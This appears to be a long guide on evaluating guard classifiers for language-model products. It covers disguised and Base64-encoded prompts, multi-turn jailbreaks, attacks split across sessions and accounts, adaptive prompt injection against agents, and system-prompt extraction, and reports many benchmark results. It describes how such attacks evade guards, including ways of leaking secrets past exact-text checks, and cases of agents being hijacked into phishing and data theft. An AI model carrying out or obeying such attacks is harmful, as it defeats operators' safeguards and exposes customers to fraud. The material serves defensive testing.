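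Some of the labels may also be wrong. A guard that flags everything has a recall of 100%, and its precision equals the share of prompts labelled unsafe. For such a guard, an F1 of 47.3% means that only about 31% of the encoded prompts were labelled unsafe, although they all came from a collection of attacks. Three language models assigned the labels by majority vote, and they may have failed to decode some of the prompts. If so, a guard that correctly decoded and flagged a harmful prompt would sometimes be scored as wrong.

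However, bad labels can't explain all of the drop. With 31% of the prompts labelled unsafe, PolyGuard's F1 of 4.6% means it caught fewer than a tenth of those, and WildGuard caught none.

The guards also did poorly at justifying their verdicts. Four of them give explanations, and Wu and colleagues measured how much these overlapped with the passages that the labelling models had marked as evidence. All four scored below 15%, so a tester shouldn't rely on the explanations to find out what a guard reacted to.

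### A matched test

TRACE has no harmless encoded prompts, and without them a tester can't tell whether a guard has detected the attack in an encoded prompt or only the encoding. The filter in *Broken-Token* (2025) measures the average number of characters per token, the pieces into which a model divides text. This average alone distinguishes Base64 from ordinary text with more than 99% accuracy, but it doesn't measure what the text means. A guard that blocked all Base64 would catch every attack in a test of Base64 attacks, but it would also block developers who paste in log files, login tokens or e-mail attachments. Zhang and colleagues found a more extreme case in QGuard, which blocked every attack in their main comparison and nearly all the harmless prompts.

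A matched test applies the same disguise to harmful and harmless requests:

1. Collect a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones on similar topics. Run both in plain text and record the recall and the false-block rate.
2. Apply one transformation, such as Base64, to every request in both sets. Any plain text around the request must also be the same in both.
3. Run the guard again with the same threshold and compare the two rates with those from step 1.
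4. Repeat this for each transformation and report the results separately.

If recall falls on disguised text and the false-block rate doesn't rise, the guard probably can't decode the text. If both rates rise, the guard is reacting to the disguise itself. A guard that decodes the text correctly will have about the same rates as it did on the undisguised version.

The surrounding text in step 2 is easy to get wrong. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) rightly pairs a risky example with a harmless one for each type of disguise. For text with random characters inserted, the harmless example is a question about an order whose number mixes letters and digits. But in the Base64 pair, the risky prompt is a request to decode a message and carry it out, while the harmless one is a request to decode a message and display it. A guard could tell these apart by the surrounding text, without decoding either message.

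Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, tested their own guard on 345 harmful and 450 harmless requests in Russian. They paired harmful topics with harmless ones, such as drugs with pharmacology, and applied eight transformations to both sets, including transliteration, random capitals and typing with the wrong keyboard layout. The disguises made the guard worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as recall fell from 95.9% to 87.7% and the false-block rate rose from 5.3% to 13.9%. The guard blocked 26% of the harmless requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout. Oblakov and colleagues tried several changes to the training, but reducing one kind of error repeatedly increased the other.

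The plain-text comparison has to use the same harmless requests as the disguised test. The guard wrongly blocked 1.6% of a larger set of 4,234 harmless requests in plain text, so comparing that figure with the 13.9% for disguised requests would have greatly exaggerated the effect of the disguises.

The researchers also tested other guards on these requests. Llama Guard 4 missed 38% of the harmful ones in plain text and only 16% in disguise, but its false-block rate rose from 7% to 24%. Part of this rise may come from the change of prompts, since the 7% is for the larger harmless set. A test made only of attacks would not measure false blocks, so disguising a request would seem to make it easier to catch.

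Each request appears both in plain text and in disguise, so McNemar's test can compare a guard's results on the two versions, just as it can compare two guards. Eight disguised versions of each of 300 requests count as 300 independent cases, not 2,400.

Testers should write their own version of each transformation. An earlier build of HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 67.5% of the harmful requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout. The program that made its training examples converted a handful of letters differently from the program that made the test. After the developers made the two programs agree and rebalanced the training data, the guard missed 12.5%. More than one thing changed between the builds, but the drop suggests that a guard can learn one program's version of a disguise and fail on a slightly different one. A test that uses the vendor's program wouldn't reveal that weakness.

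### Can the protected model read it?

If the model can't read an encoded attack, the attack will fail even when the guard misses it.

To check whether the model can read disguised text, the tester can also send it the disguised harmless requests without the guard and count how many it answers correctly. Questions with short, known answers work best, such as how many days a customer has to return a kettle. If the model answers nearly as many correctly in Base64 as in plain text, it can read Base64. If it answers almost none, attacks in that form are not yet a threat, and the tester should report them separately. If an agent can run code, the tester should switch its tools on for this check, because it may be able to decode text with a program.

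Some guards depend on the model's ability to read the text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested detectors that examine a model's internal activity instead of the text. On five ciphers, their AUC was about 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The researchers attribute this to the model, a version of Llama 3.1, being unable to interpret the ciphers, so its internal activity contained no sign of harmful intent.

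A small guard that reads the text itself may be unable to read an encoding that a large model reads easily, and testers most need to find these cases. Testers should repeat the readability check whenever the operator replaces the model, because the new model may be able to read disguised text that the old one could not.

### Decoding before classification

One remedy is to convert disguised text into plain text before the guard classifies it. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) tested a small classifier on 100 harmful prompts in Base64. The classifier caught 7% of them undecoded and 100% when a program decoded them first. But all 2,000 harmless test prompts were in plain text, so the test doesn't measure how often the guard would block harmless Base64.

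Decoding doesn't help with attacks that alter the prompt in ways other than encoding. The same guard caught none of 60 DrAttack prompts at its default threshold. Ahmed and colleagues report that a much lower threshold caught all 60, but the scores they give for most of these prompts are below that threshold too.

A decoder can also mistake ordinary text for code. The rule in the Reflex-Guard paper matches any four consecutive characters that are valid in Base64, so it matches the word "shop". *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026), which concerns finding personal data in web traffic, describes a more cautious program that decodes a passage only if it fits a strict pattern and the result is mostly readable text. The program keeps both the original and the decoded version. A tester should run ordinary messages containing order numbers, web addresses and product codes through the decoder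 and check that they come out unchanged.

Look-alike and invisible characters need normalisation, which replaces different ways of writing the same text with a single standard form. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has different numbers for the Latin letter "a" and the identical-looking Cyrillic one, so swapping them gives a classifier unfamiliar tokens. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), replacing 20% of characters with look-alikes reduced the success of a detector of AI-written text from 100% to 59%. Guards that read tokens could have the same weakness.

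Standard Unicode normalisation isn't enough to undo disguised text. *TokSuite* (2025) describes its main forms, one of which combines a letter and a separate accent into a single character. A more aggressive form also replaces variants such as a superscript 2 with an ordinary 2, so 10² becomes 102. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) notes that decomposing characters in this way doesn't repair look-alikes, because Unicode treats them as distinct letters. Its program therefore replaces look-alikes using a separate table, then strips accents and removes invisible characters.

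Each of these steps can damage legitimate text. Replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin ones garbles Russian, stripping accents changes the meaning of words in many languages, and removing invisible characters stops some scripts and emoji from displaying correctly. The false-block rate should therefore be measured again with normalisation switched on, using ordinary messages in every language customers write in.

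The tester also needs to know which version of the text reaches the model. If the guard checks a cleaned (normalised) copy and the model receives the original, the two may interpret the message differently. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting both versions, recording any characters that normalisation removes, and making sure the guard and the model divide unusual characters into tokens in the same way. For each disguised test prompt, the tester can log and compare the text that the guard and the model received.

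## How is a guard tested against attacks spread over a conversation?

A customer can also get round the kettle shop's rule against mocking competitors one step at a time. They might ask how the shop's kettle compares with a rival's, ask for the comparison as a dialogue between two shopkeepers, and then write "make it funnier" four times. The assistant may be mocking the rival by the last answer, but none of the customer's messages breaks the rule, so a guard that reads only the latest one has no reason to block it.

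Testing a guard only on single prompts can greatly overstate how well it protects. *Alignment Is Local* (2026) tested three models that operate software through its on-screen interface. With a guardrail on, attacks spread over four turns succeeded about 20 percentage points more often than separate prompts did. Against Claude, four-turn attacks succeeded 44.2% of the time with the guardrail on, compared with 33.7% for single prompts with no guardrail.

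### How attackers spread a request

In gradual steering, the attacker starts on a harmless subject and moves towards a forbidden one in small steps, each building on the last answer. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes Crescendo, a well-known attack of this kind, as a series of innocuous requests that reaches harmful content only after enough shared context has built up. Ordinary conversations also change subject, so a change of subject is weak evidence of an attack.

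Other attackers split a task into innocent parts. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who used language models to apply for jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and interview answers, which many honest applicants also want. Unlike in DrAttack, the attacker reassembles the parts, so no answer has to contain anything forbidden and an output guard may have nothing to detect.

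The attacker can also send the parts in different sessions or from different accounts. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) treats this as a separate and harder problem, because even a guard that reads a whole conversation sees only one part of the task.

### Scoring the whole conversation

Scoring each message separately gives misleading results. Suppose an attack takes ten messages and only the tenth answer would be harmful. A guard that passes the first nine messages and blocks the tenth has stopped the attack, but its recall by message is 10%. Recall by message can also overstate a guard's protection, because an attacker who retries needs only one success. The right unit to score is the whole conversation, which also counts as one case when the tester calculates a margin of error.

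*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) uses two per-conversation rates. Attack success is the share of attacking conversations in which at least one harmful answer reaches the user. The false-block rate is the share of harmless conversations that the guard halts. The harmless conversations should be about as long as the attacks, partly because each extra message is another chance of a false block. If only the attacks are long, a guard could also score well by reacting to length.

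Testers should also record the turn at which the guard first raises an alarm and compare it with the turn at which the harm occurs. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) does this with a "harm window", which opens when an agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. In one transcript, at message 25 the agent commits to sending a phishing e-mail, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. An alarm at message 1 is too early to count, and one at message 71 is too late.

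Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitors (guards that read an agent's transcript as it grows) on about 6,200 transcripts. Monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished split tasks from harmless ones well (AUC 0.95), but every monitor timed its alarms poorly on split tasks. A narrow window can't fully explain the poor timing, because the median window for split tasks was ten messages.

Zhang and colleagues count an attack as stopped no matter how early the guard halts it, while Pramod and colleagues give no credit for an alarm before the window opens. Counting early stops is reasonable because an operator mostly cares that no harm occurred, provided that the test also reveals guards that raise an alarm on every conversation. Testers can check for this by pairing each attack with a harmless conversation that starts the same way, as in the matched tests for disguised text.

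The test should also copy what the product does after a block. If the product withholds one answer and lets the user carry on, the attacker can rephrase the request, so the test conversation should continue after the block.

### A fixed script and a live attacker

Wang and colleagues included two conversational attacks in their tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. ActorAttack splits a harmful goal into questions about related people and things, and the tests used 600 fixed scripts of it. X-Teaming used a second language model to plan each conversation, revise its messages in response to what happened, and check whether the attack had worked. X-Teaming started from the same 100 harmful instructions as most of the single-prompt attacks.

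| Guard | ActorAttack success | X-Teaming success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 91% |
| Llama Guard (output) | 22.3% | 96% |
| WildGuard (output) | 14.8% | 95% |
| GuardReasoner (output) | 10.7% | 95% |
| SmoothLLM | 89.3% | 85% |
| GradientCuff | 11.8% | 64% |

GuardReasoner did best against the fixed scripts, cutting successful attacks by more than half, but it made no measurable difference to X-Teaming. Most other guards also left X-Teaming's success rate above 90%. The attacks differ in other ways too, so X-Teaming's ability to adapt may not explain the whole gap. But a buyer who tested GuardReasoner only with fixed scripts would have badly overestimated it.

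GradientCuff did best against X-Teaming, though nearly two-thirds of the attacks still succeeded. It analyses gradients inside the protected model, so an operator who rents a closed model can't use it. It also wrongly blocked 8.3% of 805 ordinary instructions, more than any other guard in the comparison.

Wang and colleagues call the output versions of Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner "session-level" guards, and conclude that such guards are highly vulnerable to advanced conversational attacks. The label is misleading because these versions read a question together with its answer, not the whole conversation. According to Zhang and colleagues, WildGuard can't use earlier turns, but the design of Llama Guard 3, a later version than the one Wang and colleagues tested, allows it. The three guards' poor results are therefore weak evidence of how well a guard could do with the full history.

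### Stronger results from 2026

Zhang and colleagues had one language model attack another, using 13 strategies across ten topics. In one dataset Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in another GPT-4.1 attacked GPT-5. A third dataset combined attacks written by people with harmless conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs. They set each guard's threshold to halt 5% of harmless conversations, so the attack success rates are comparable. In the results below, the attacked models had instructions to comply readily, so stopping an attack depended mostly on the guard.

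| Guard | Uses earlier turns? | Gemini attacks | GPT attacks | Human attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | Yes | 73.1% | 59.1% | 69.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | No | 47.6% | 28.4% | 68.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | Yes | 51.0% | 53.8% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | No | 21.2% | 9.6% | 56.2% |
| WildGuard | No | 13.0% | 3.8% | 62.9% |
| Conf-Guard | Varies | 12.5% | 3.4% | 47.2% |

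Conf-Guard combines an existing classifier with a measure of how much a turn differs from ordinary ones. It had the lowest attack success rate on all three datasets, but barely beat WildGuard on the machine-written attacks. Its lead was larger on the human attacks, though nearly half of those still succeeded. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 90 human attacks, so the margin of error is roughly 10 points.

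These results look much better than those against X-Teaming, but the tests aren't equivalent. Zhang and colleagues scored the guards on recorded conversations, so the attacker could react to the model's answers but not to being blocked by a guard. The harmless conversations in the machine-written datasets also seem easy to judge. GPT-4.1, acting as a guard, halted none of them, but it halted 13.5% of the WildChat conversations.

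Conf-Guard also provides a way to choose a threshold. The operator collects n attacking conversations and picks the least strict threshold that stops at least (n + 1)γ of them in time, where γ is the share of attacks the operator wants to stop. To stop 90% with a sample of 60, the threshold must stop 55 of them. On average, the guard will then stop at least 90% of new attacks if they come from the same source as the sample. In tests on strategies missing from the sample, the guarantee held in most cases but not all. The guarantee also doesn't limit false blocks.

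The best result on a large test comes from the security company Zscaler. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that summarises each turn and then looks for patterns across the summaries. On 14,038 conversations, it caught 92.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of harmless conversations, compared with 78.3% and 5.8% for Claude Opus 4.7.

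The detector had an advantage because its training data included many of the same public collections and kinds of synthetic attack as the test. Hu and colleagues removed overlapping conversations, but Fomin's results suggest that familiar sources can still raise a score. The test also gave the detector each conversation up to the last user message, by which time the assistant may already have given a harmful answer, so the 92.1% doesn't measure how many attacks the detector would stop in time. A live guard would check after every turn, which would probably cause more false blocks.

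### How much history the guard receives

A tester can run the guard on the same conversations with only the latest message, with the last few turns and with the full history. More history doesn't always help. Llama Guard 3 did worse with more history on every machine-written dataset and only slightly better in most of the tests with human attacks. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, Llama 3.3 70B caught 36.2% of attacks when it read the last four turns, and 37.0% when it examined the full conversation from three angles and took a majority vote. The false-block rates were almost the same.

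Guards can also process only a limited amount of text, and the tester needs to know what the product discards. Hu and colleagues' detector keeps the most recent 24 turns and at most 256 tokens of each, but the longest conversation in their test had 102 turns. To test the effect of this limit, the tester can take attacks that the guard catches, insert 5, 20 and then 50 harmless turns after the most revealing message, and measure recall each time. A sharp drop at one length suggests that the guard has discarded that message.

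A test can also vary how the guard combines evidence from different turns. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) shows why averaging is a poor choice. If every turn has a risk score of 0.5, the average stays at 0.5 however long the conversation runs, and never reaches a threshold of 0.7. Corll's formula starts with the highest score of any turn and adds 0.45 times the share of turns that look suspicious, with further additions for variety, escalation and repetition. Under this formula, four turns at 0.5 score 0.95, and the guard blocks the conversation.

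When text patterns scored each turn, this formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations. Corll built nearly all the attacks from sentences with typical injection wording. On SafeMTData, the collection that supplied the ActorAttack scripts, the formula caught nothing because the messages use innocuous language, and adding up risk across turns can't help if every turn scores zero.

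A test can also fail to show whether cumulative scoring matters. In *HRGuard* (2026), a paper on manipulation in relationships, the guard was triggered about equally often whether turns were scored separately or cumulatively. For most of the models tested, it was usually triggered at the second turn, which left little time for risk to accumulate. A useful test needs attacks that become recognisable only late in the conversation.

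### Attacks across sessions and accounts

Brown and colleagues tested whether a guard could recognise single parts of split biology and cybersecurity tasks. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60, little better than guessing. They then tried judging each user instead of each prompt. The simplest method, reading a user's most recent prompts, failed when the attacker sent so many harmless prompts that the revealing ones were no longer among the most recent.

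They instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a language model judge them together. This raised Llama-3-70B's AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. Harmless filler still increased false positives considerably, so a test of this kind of guard should vary the proportion of filler.

The method depends on knowing which prompts came from the same user. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied attackers whose accounts the service can't connect. They tested ten policies on 91 split tasks and allowed each policy to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same pieces of work. No policy stopped the attacks within that limit. On kinds of task not used to set up the policies, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

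A better classifier wouldn't solve the problem of tasks split across accounts, because an honest user may send the same request as an attacker and differ only in what they do with the answer. Sun and colleagues suggest measures such as reliable identity checks or a cost for opening new accounts. If a vendor claims to detect split tasks, the buyer should ask whether all the parts in its test came from one account.

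### What reading more history costs

A guard that rereads the whole conversation at every turn processes far more text than one that reads each message once. If all messages are the same length, it processes (n + 1)/2 times as much over n messages, or 10.5 times as much over 20. Hu and colleagues reduce this work by processing each turn separately and comparing short summaries. *Defensive M2S* (2026) trains guards on conversations compressed into a single prompt. Corll cites a recall of 93.8% for this method with 94.6% fewer tokens. Compression may remove the detail that reveals an attack, so the buyer should test the guard with compression switched on.

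How extra context affects false blocks depends on the guard. It can explain an odd request, but it can also make a harmless conversation look like an escalating attack. One version of Hu and colleagues' detector, whose final stage compared summaries of the turns without access to their wording, wrongly flagged 5.1% of harmless conversations, compared with 2.8% for the full version. Long tutorials and troubleshooting sessions are useful harmless test cases because they become more specific as they go on.

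Privacy depends on where the guard runs and how long it keeps messages. The protected model usually needs the current conversation anyway, so a guard on the operator's servers may not have to store anything extra. A guard hosted by a vendor receives the full conversation, including any address or health problem the customer mentioned earlier. Tracking users across sessions is more intrusive because the operator must keep each person's most suspicious-looking messages, and for most people those will be false alarms.

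Encryption could keep messages hidden from the company running the guard. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran three existing guards on encrypted text. The encrypted guards' decisions closely matched those of the ordinary versions, so they also share their weaknesses. The paper notes that conversational attacks remain particularly hard for existing guards.

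## How does a guard hold up when the attacker adapts to it?

A static test uses attacks written before anyone tried them on the guard, so it mostly measures how the guard handles past attacks. Real attackers adapt to the guard's responses. For example, a customer who wants a refund for a kettle they never bought will rewrite a failed message and try again, but a static test doesn't include the rewritten message.

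In an adaptive test, the attacker revises attacks after seeing how the system responds, which can change the results a lot. CAISI, a centre within NIST, tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and described the experiment in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for this model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, so the increase doesn't come from tailoring the attacks to the test cases. Separate defences are also vulnerable to adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used them to get past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

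### Four conditions

The word "adaptive" doesn't reveal how hard the testers tried. To interpret a result, a buyer needs to know four things about the attacker.

An attacker's knowledge can range from not knowing whether a guard exists to having its full design. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker knows every technical detail except secret credentials. That is a sensible assumption for any guard that people can download, because an attacker can practise on a private copy for as long as they like.

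Attackers differ in how much feedback they see. A customer who gets a stock apology learns that something blocked the message. An attacker who can see the product's risk score learns much more, because the score shows whether each change helped. Someone who hides a payment instruction in a product review may learn only whether the money arrived.

The limit on an attacker's attempts in a test should resemble what the real service allows before it locks someone out. It might be a number of messages, accounts or hours.

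Testers could count an attack as successful if it gets past the guard, if it obtains any forbidden answer, or only if that answer is detailed enough to be useful. With agents, they can often check the result directly, such as whether a payment went out.

### Six rounds of revision

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, June 2026) presents an adaptive test for indirect injection that needs no human attackers. The test extends AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do simulated jobs while reading text that an attacker may have altered. The main tests covered banking, travel and office messaging, with 389 combinations of a user's request and an attacker's goal. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with five agents. Two of the defences add warnings or markers to the prompt, four filter what the agent reads, and four restrict what it may do.

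The attacker knows the general kinds of defence that exist but not which one is installed, and sees only how often each injection succeeded. In each of six rounds, a language model reviews the earlier attempts, guesses why they succeeded or failed, and writes one new injection. An attack succeeds when the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Each injection is tried on several users' requests. The banking tests have 16 such requests, so six rounds could take up to 96 runs of the agent.

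These are the attack success rates for the four filters on an agent running GPT-4o-mini.

| Filter | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Adaptive attack, banking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 67.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 54.2% | 49.4% | 61.1% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 40.3% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 56.3% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 22.2% |

PIGuard stopped every attack in the static test, so a buyer who relied on that test would choose it. Under adaptive attack, it let through nearly twice as many attacks as ProtectAI, and in banking, where a failure means a stolen payment, it was only slightly better than no filter. But the ranking depends on the agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, PIGuard still let through the smallest share of attacks of the four, at 4.6%.

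In the first two rows, the adaptive attack did worse than the static one. Ma and colleagues required the final injection to be new, so the program couldn't reuse the original attack even when it worked better. A real attacker could reuse it, so the higher of the two figures is the better estimate of the risk.

The filters also did worse when users gave vague instructions. Adaptive attacks against PIGuard succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the whole task, and 54.2% when the user had asked the agent to do whatever a document said. The 54.2% figure comes from only 24 cases, but another benchmark showed a similar pattern in two of its three settings. A test that includes only precise requests will probably overstate how well a filter works.

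Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted almost all the attacks on its own. With no guard installed, the static attack succeeded in only one of 389 cases (0.3%), so PIGuard's score of 0.0% on this agent means that it prevented at most one attack. Adaptive attacks raised the unguarded rate only to 1.8%, so neither kind of attack can separate good guards from bad ones on this agent. For a buyer who plans to use such a model, a filter may add little protection against these attacks.

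The AutoDojo figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little. The three classifiers scored each sentence separately, which may not be how a buyer would use them. PIGuard and ProtectAI stopped agents from finishing many ordinary tasks, while some defences that restrict actions held up much better.

He et al. found a similar gap with different attacks. They tested seven defences on a small Qwen model and recorded the success rate of the most successful attack against each. The average rose from 21.7% for static attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. However, the static figure comes from 420 cases and the adaptive one from 40 that they selected as vulnerable, so the selection may explain part of the rise.

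### Success as a curve

A single success rate hides how much an attacker gains by persisting, like the customer in the earlier example who resends a blocked message. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives an example in which each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is about 60% within 90 attempts and 98% within 400.

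Real attempts are rarely independent, so testers have to measure the curve. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The second row below shows what the formula predicts from the first attempt.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured attack success | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% |
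| Predicted if attempts were independent | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but badly for 100, probably because some attacks are much harder than others, so the easy ones succeed early and the rest keep failing. Extrapolating from one attempt would have made this model look nearly defenceless.

Testers need to measure attack success over repeated attempts both with and without a guard to show what it contributes. VentureBeat reported this comparison for Claude Opus 4.6 operating software through its on-screen interface. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%, which still gave a persistent attacker better than even odds. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed on all 200 attempts even without safeguards, so results from one setting shouldn't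 be assumed to hold in another.

A curve can show how often attacks succeed as an attacker either retries or adapts, which are different things. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimates that at least one of ten varied attempts against a small model would succeed 99.8% of the time, compared with 93.6% for one prompt sent ten times. Adding a warning to the prompt cut success on a single attempt from about 50% to 46%, a difference well within the margin of error, and lowered the ten-attempt estimate only to 99.5%. For an attacker who revises the attack, the curve can plot success by round. Adaptive attacks on PIGuard with GPT-4o-mini succeeded 26.0% of the time after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Two rounds were enough to expose the weakness, though in the travel tasks most of the increase came after the sixth.

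*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the numbers of attempts before the test and reporting the results for all of them, so that nobody can pick a flattering point afterwards. It also warns that the curve depends on which program writes the attacks and which judge scores them. A longer test gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge mistakes 1% of harmless answers for successful attacks, the same formula gives a 60% chance of at least one false success in 90 attempts. A person should therefore check every success that software can't confirm.

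*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a single score that discounts each success according to how many extra queries it took. The score is convenient for ranking attacks, but a buyer is better off with the curve of success rate against number of queries. A few quick successes can produce the same score as many slow ones, and a service that locks accounts after five failed attempts stops only the slow ones.

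### Two defences that held

Adaptive attackers don't always succeed. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) tested nine configurations, including one with no defence. The researchers hid three secrets, such as a login token, in a chatbot's instructions. A second language model then tried to extract them, sending ten messages a round for up to 500 rounds and building on the messages that had revealed the most.

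Five of the defences eventually failed almost completely. A combination of text patterns and a language-model classifier on the input failed first, at round 39, and security rules repeated at both ends of the instructions lasted longest, until round 277. None had failed that badly after 25 rounds, so a test that stopped there would have made them look much safer than they were. The exception was an output check in ordinary application code that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on configurations with this check, although their description of the runs implies 30,000 attacks.

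The task was very narrow, however. The check and the program that counted leaks both looked for exact text, so the check would block almost any reply that the program would have counted. A secret spelled out letter by letter or encoded in Base64 could have passed the check without being counted. The attacker ranked its messages by the same leak score, so an encoded leak would not have raised a message's rank. Each attack was a single message. Deep and colleagues mostly work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

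The result is still useful for an operator with a short list of strings that must never leave the system, because a text search catches a match no matter what the attacker's prompt says. Keeping such secrets out of the model's instructions, as Deep and colleagues recommend, is even safer. But the result doesn't help a shop that forbids its assistant from mocking competitors, because there is no list of strings to search for.

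The other result concerns a much harder task. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's guards that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The guards combine a small detector that reads the model's internal activity with a language model that judges suspicious exchanges. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the January 2026 version over an estimated 1,736 hours and found no universal jailbreak.

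In this test, a universal jailbreak is a single method that gets answers to all eight dangerous questions in a set, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. This measure makes sense for weapons, because building one takes many steps and a single answer may be of little use. It doesn't count a method that gets a full answer to one question, or less detailed answers to all eight. After 30 hours, the testers found one "high-risk vulnerability", a method that got answers to more than five of the questions at the required level of detail. The paper also defines a universal jailbreak elsewhere as a method that works on most of the questions in a domain, and this method meets that definition.

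Cunningham and colleagues also compare versions by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt. The newer version had one in 198,000 attempts, and the previous generation had 13 in 695,000. The newer version's rate is much lower, but if the two were equally weak, chance would still produce a count this low about 15% of the time. The testers found no universal jailbreak, but one may still exist. Testers in the bounty programme also found none in an earlier version, and experts outside the programme then found several, with substantial effort and automated tools.

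The results are still impressive, because the testers had strong incentives and far more time than most attackers would spend. But the measure suits few other businesses, because a thief who gets one unauthorised refund has completely succeeded, even if the same method works badly on seven other requests.

### Is a guard worth buying if a determined attacker can beat it?

Most attackers copy a prompt from a website, try a few variations and give up, so a guard that stops them prevents most of the abuse. Anthropic reports that its first generation of classifiers cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%. A guard can still make persistent attackers work harder. If it reduces the success rate of each independent attempt from 2% to 1%, an attacker needs 69 attempts instead of 35 for an even chance, which gives the operator about twice as many opportunities to notice and close the account. The extra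 work also deters sensible attackers when the reward is small, such as a £50 refund that would take 30 hours to win.

Layering defences can increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. When Deep and colleagues combined all their defences except the output check, 5,000 attacks extracted fragments of the instructions but none of the secrets. Each of those defences had failed after fewer than 3,000 attacks when used alone.

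The opposing argument is that attackers have to do this work only once. The first person may need 30 hours to write a message that gets past the guard, but anyone else can copy it in a minute. An attacker with a copy of the guard can also test messages privately, so the operator sees none of the failed attempts. The guard may also make the operator careless. A company that sees 0.0% of attacks succeed in a static test might let its agent make payments without approval, and would then be worse off than if it had bought no guard and kept a person approving payments.

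Public claims about jailbreaks can add to the confusion. In June 2026, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that the model's restrictions on cyberattacks had failed almost at once. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the hacker's evidence didn't show a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a real one would have to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful assistance. The two sides defined success differently. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others can find it. The scale would make such disputes easier to settle, but a count of universal jailbreaks measures little more than how many tasks a jailbreak works on.

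The argument for buying a guard is stronger when something else limits the damage. A guard that stops nine refund frauds in ten is worth having if a fixed cap limits the tenth to £50, but it is a poor reason to remove the cap. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that nobody can prevent injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. In the July figures he quotes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. That tenfold difference matters to a buyer, even though neither model is immune.

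### A test on a small budget

A buyer can learn a lot from a few hundred runs in a copy of the service with invented customers and no real money.

1. Ask each vendor for its adaptive results and the four conditions behind them. Many will have none. In a comparison of four large AI developers by VentureBeat, only Anthropic had published injection results over several attempts.
2. Choose five outcomes that would do the most damage, such as an unearned refund or the disclosure of another customer's address. CAISI recommends looking at each outcome separately, because an average can treat a harmless e-mail and a mass theft of data as equals.
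3. Run a static test on every guard, and on the model with no guard. Drop the guards that fail. If the unguarded model already resists nearly everything, measure the guard pass rate as well.
4. For each outcome, write eight ordinary requests during which the attack could happen, including some vague ones. This gives 40 cases, the number that He and colleagues used to keep their adaptive tests affordable.
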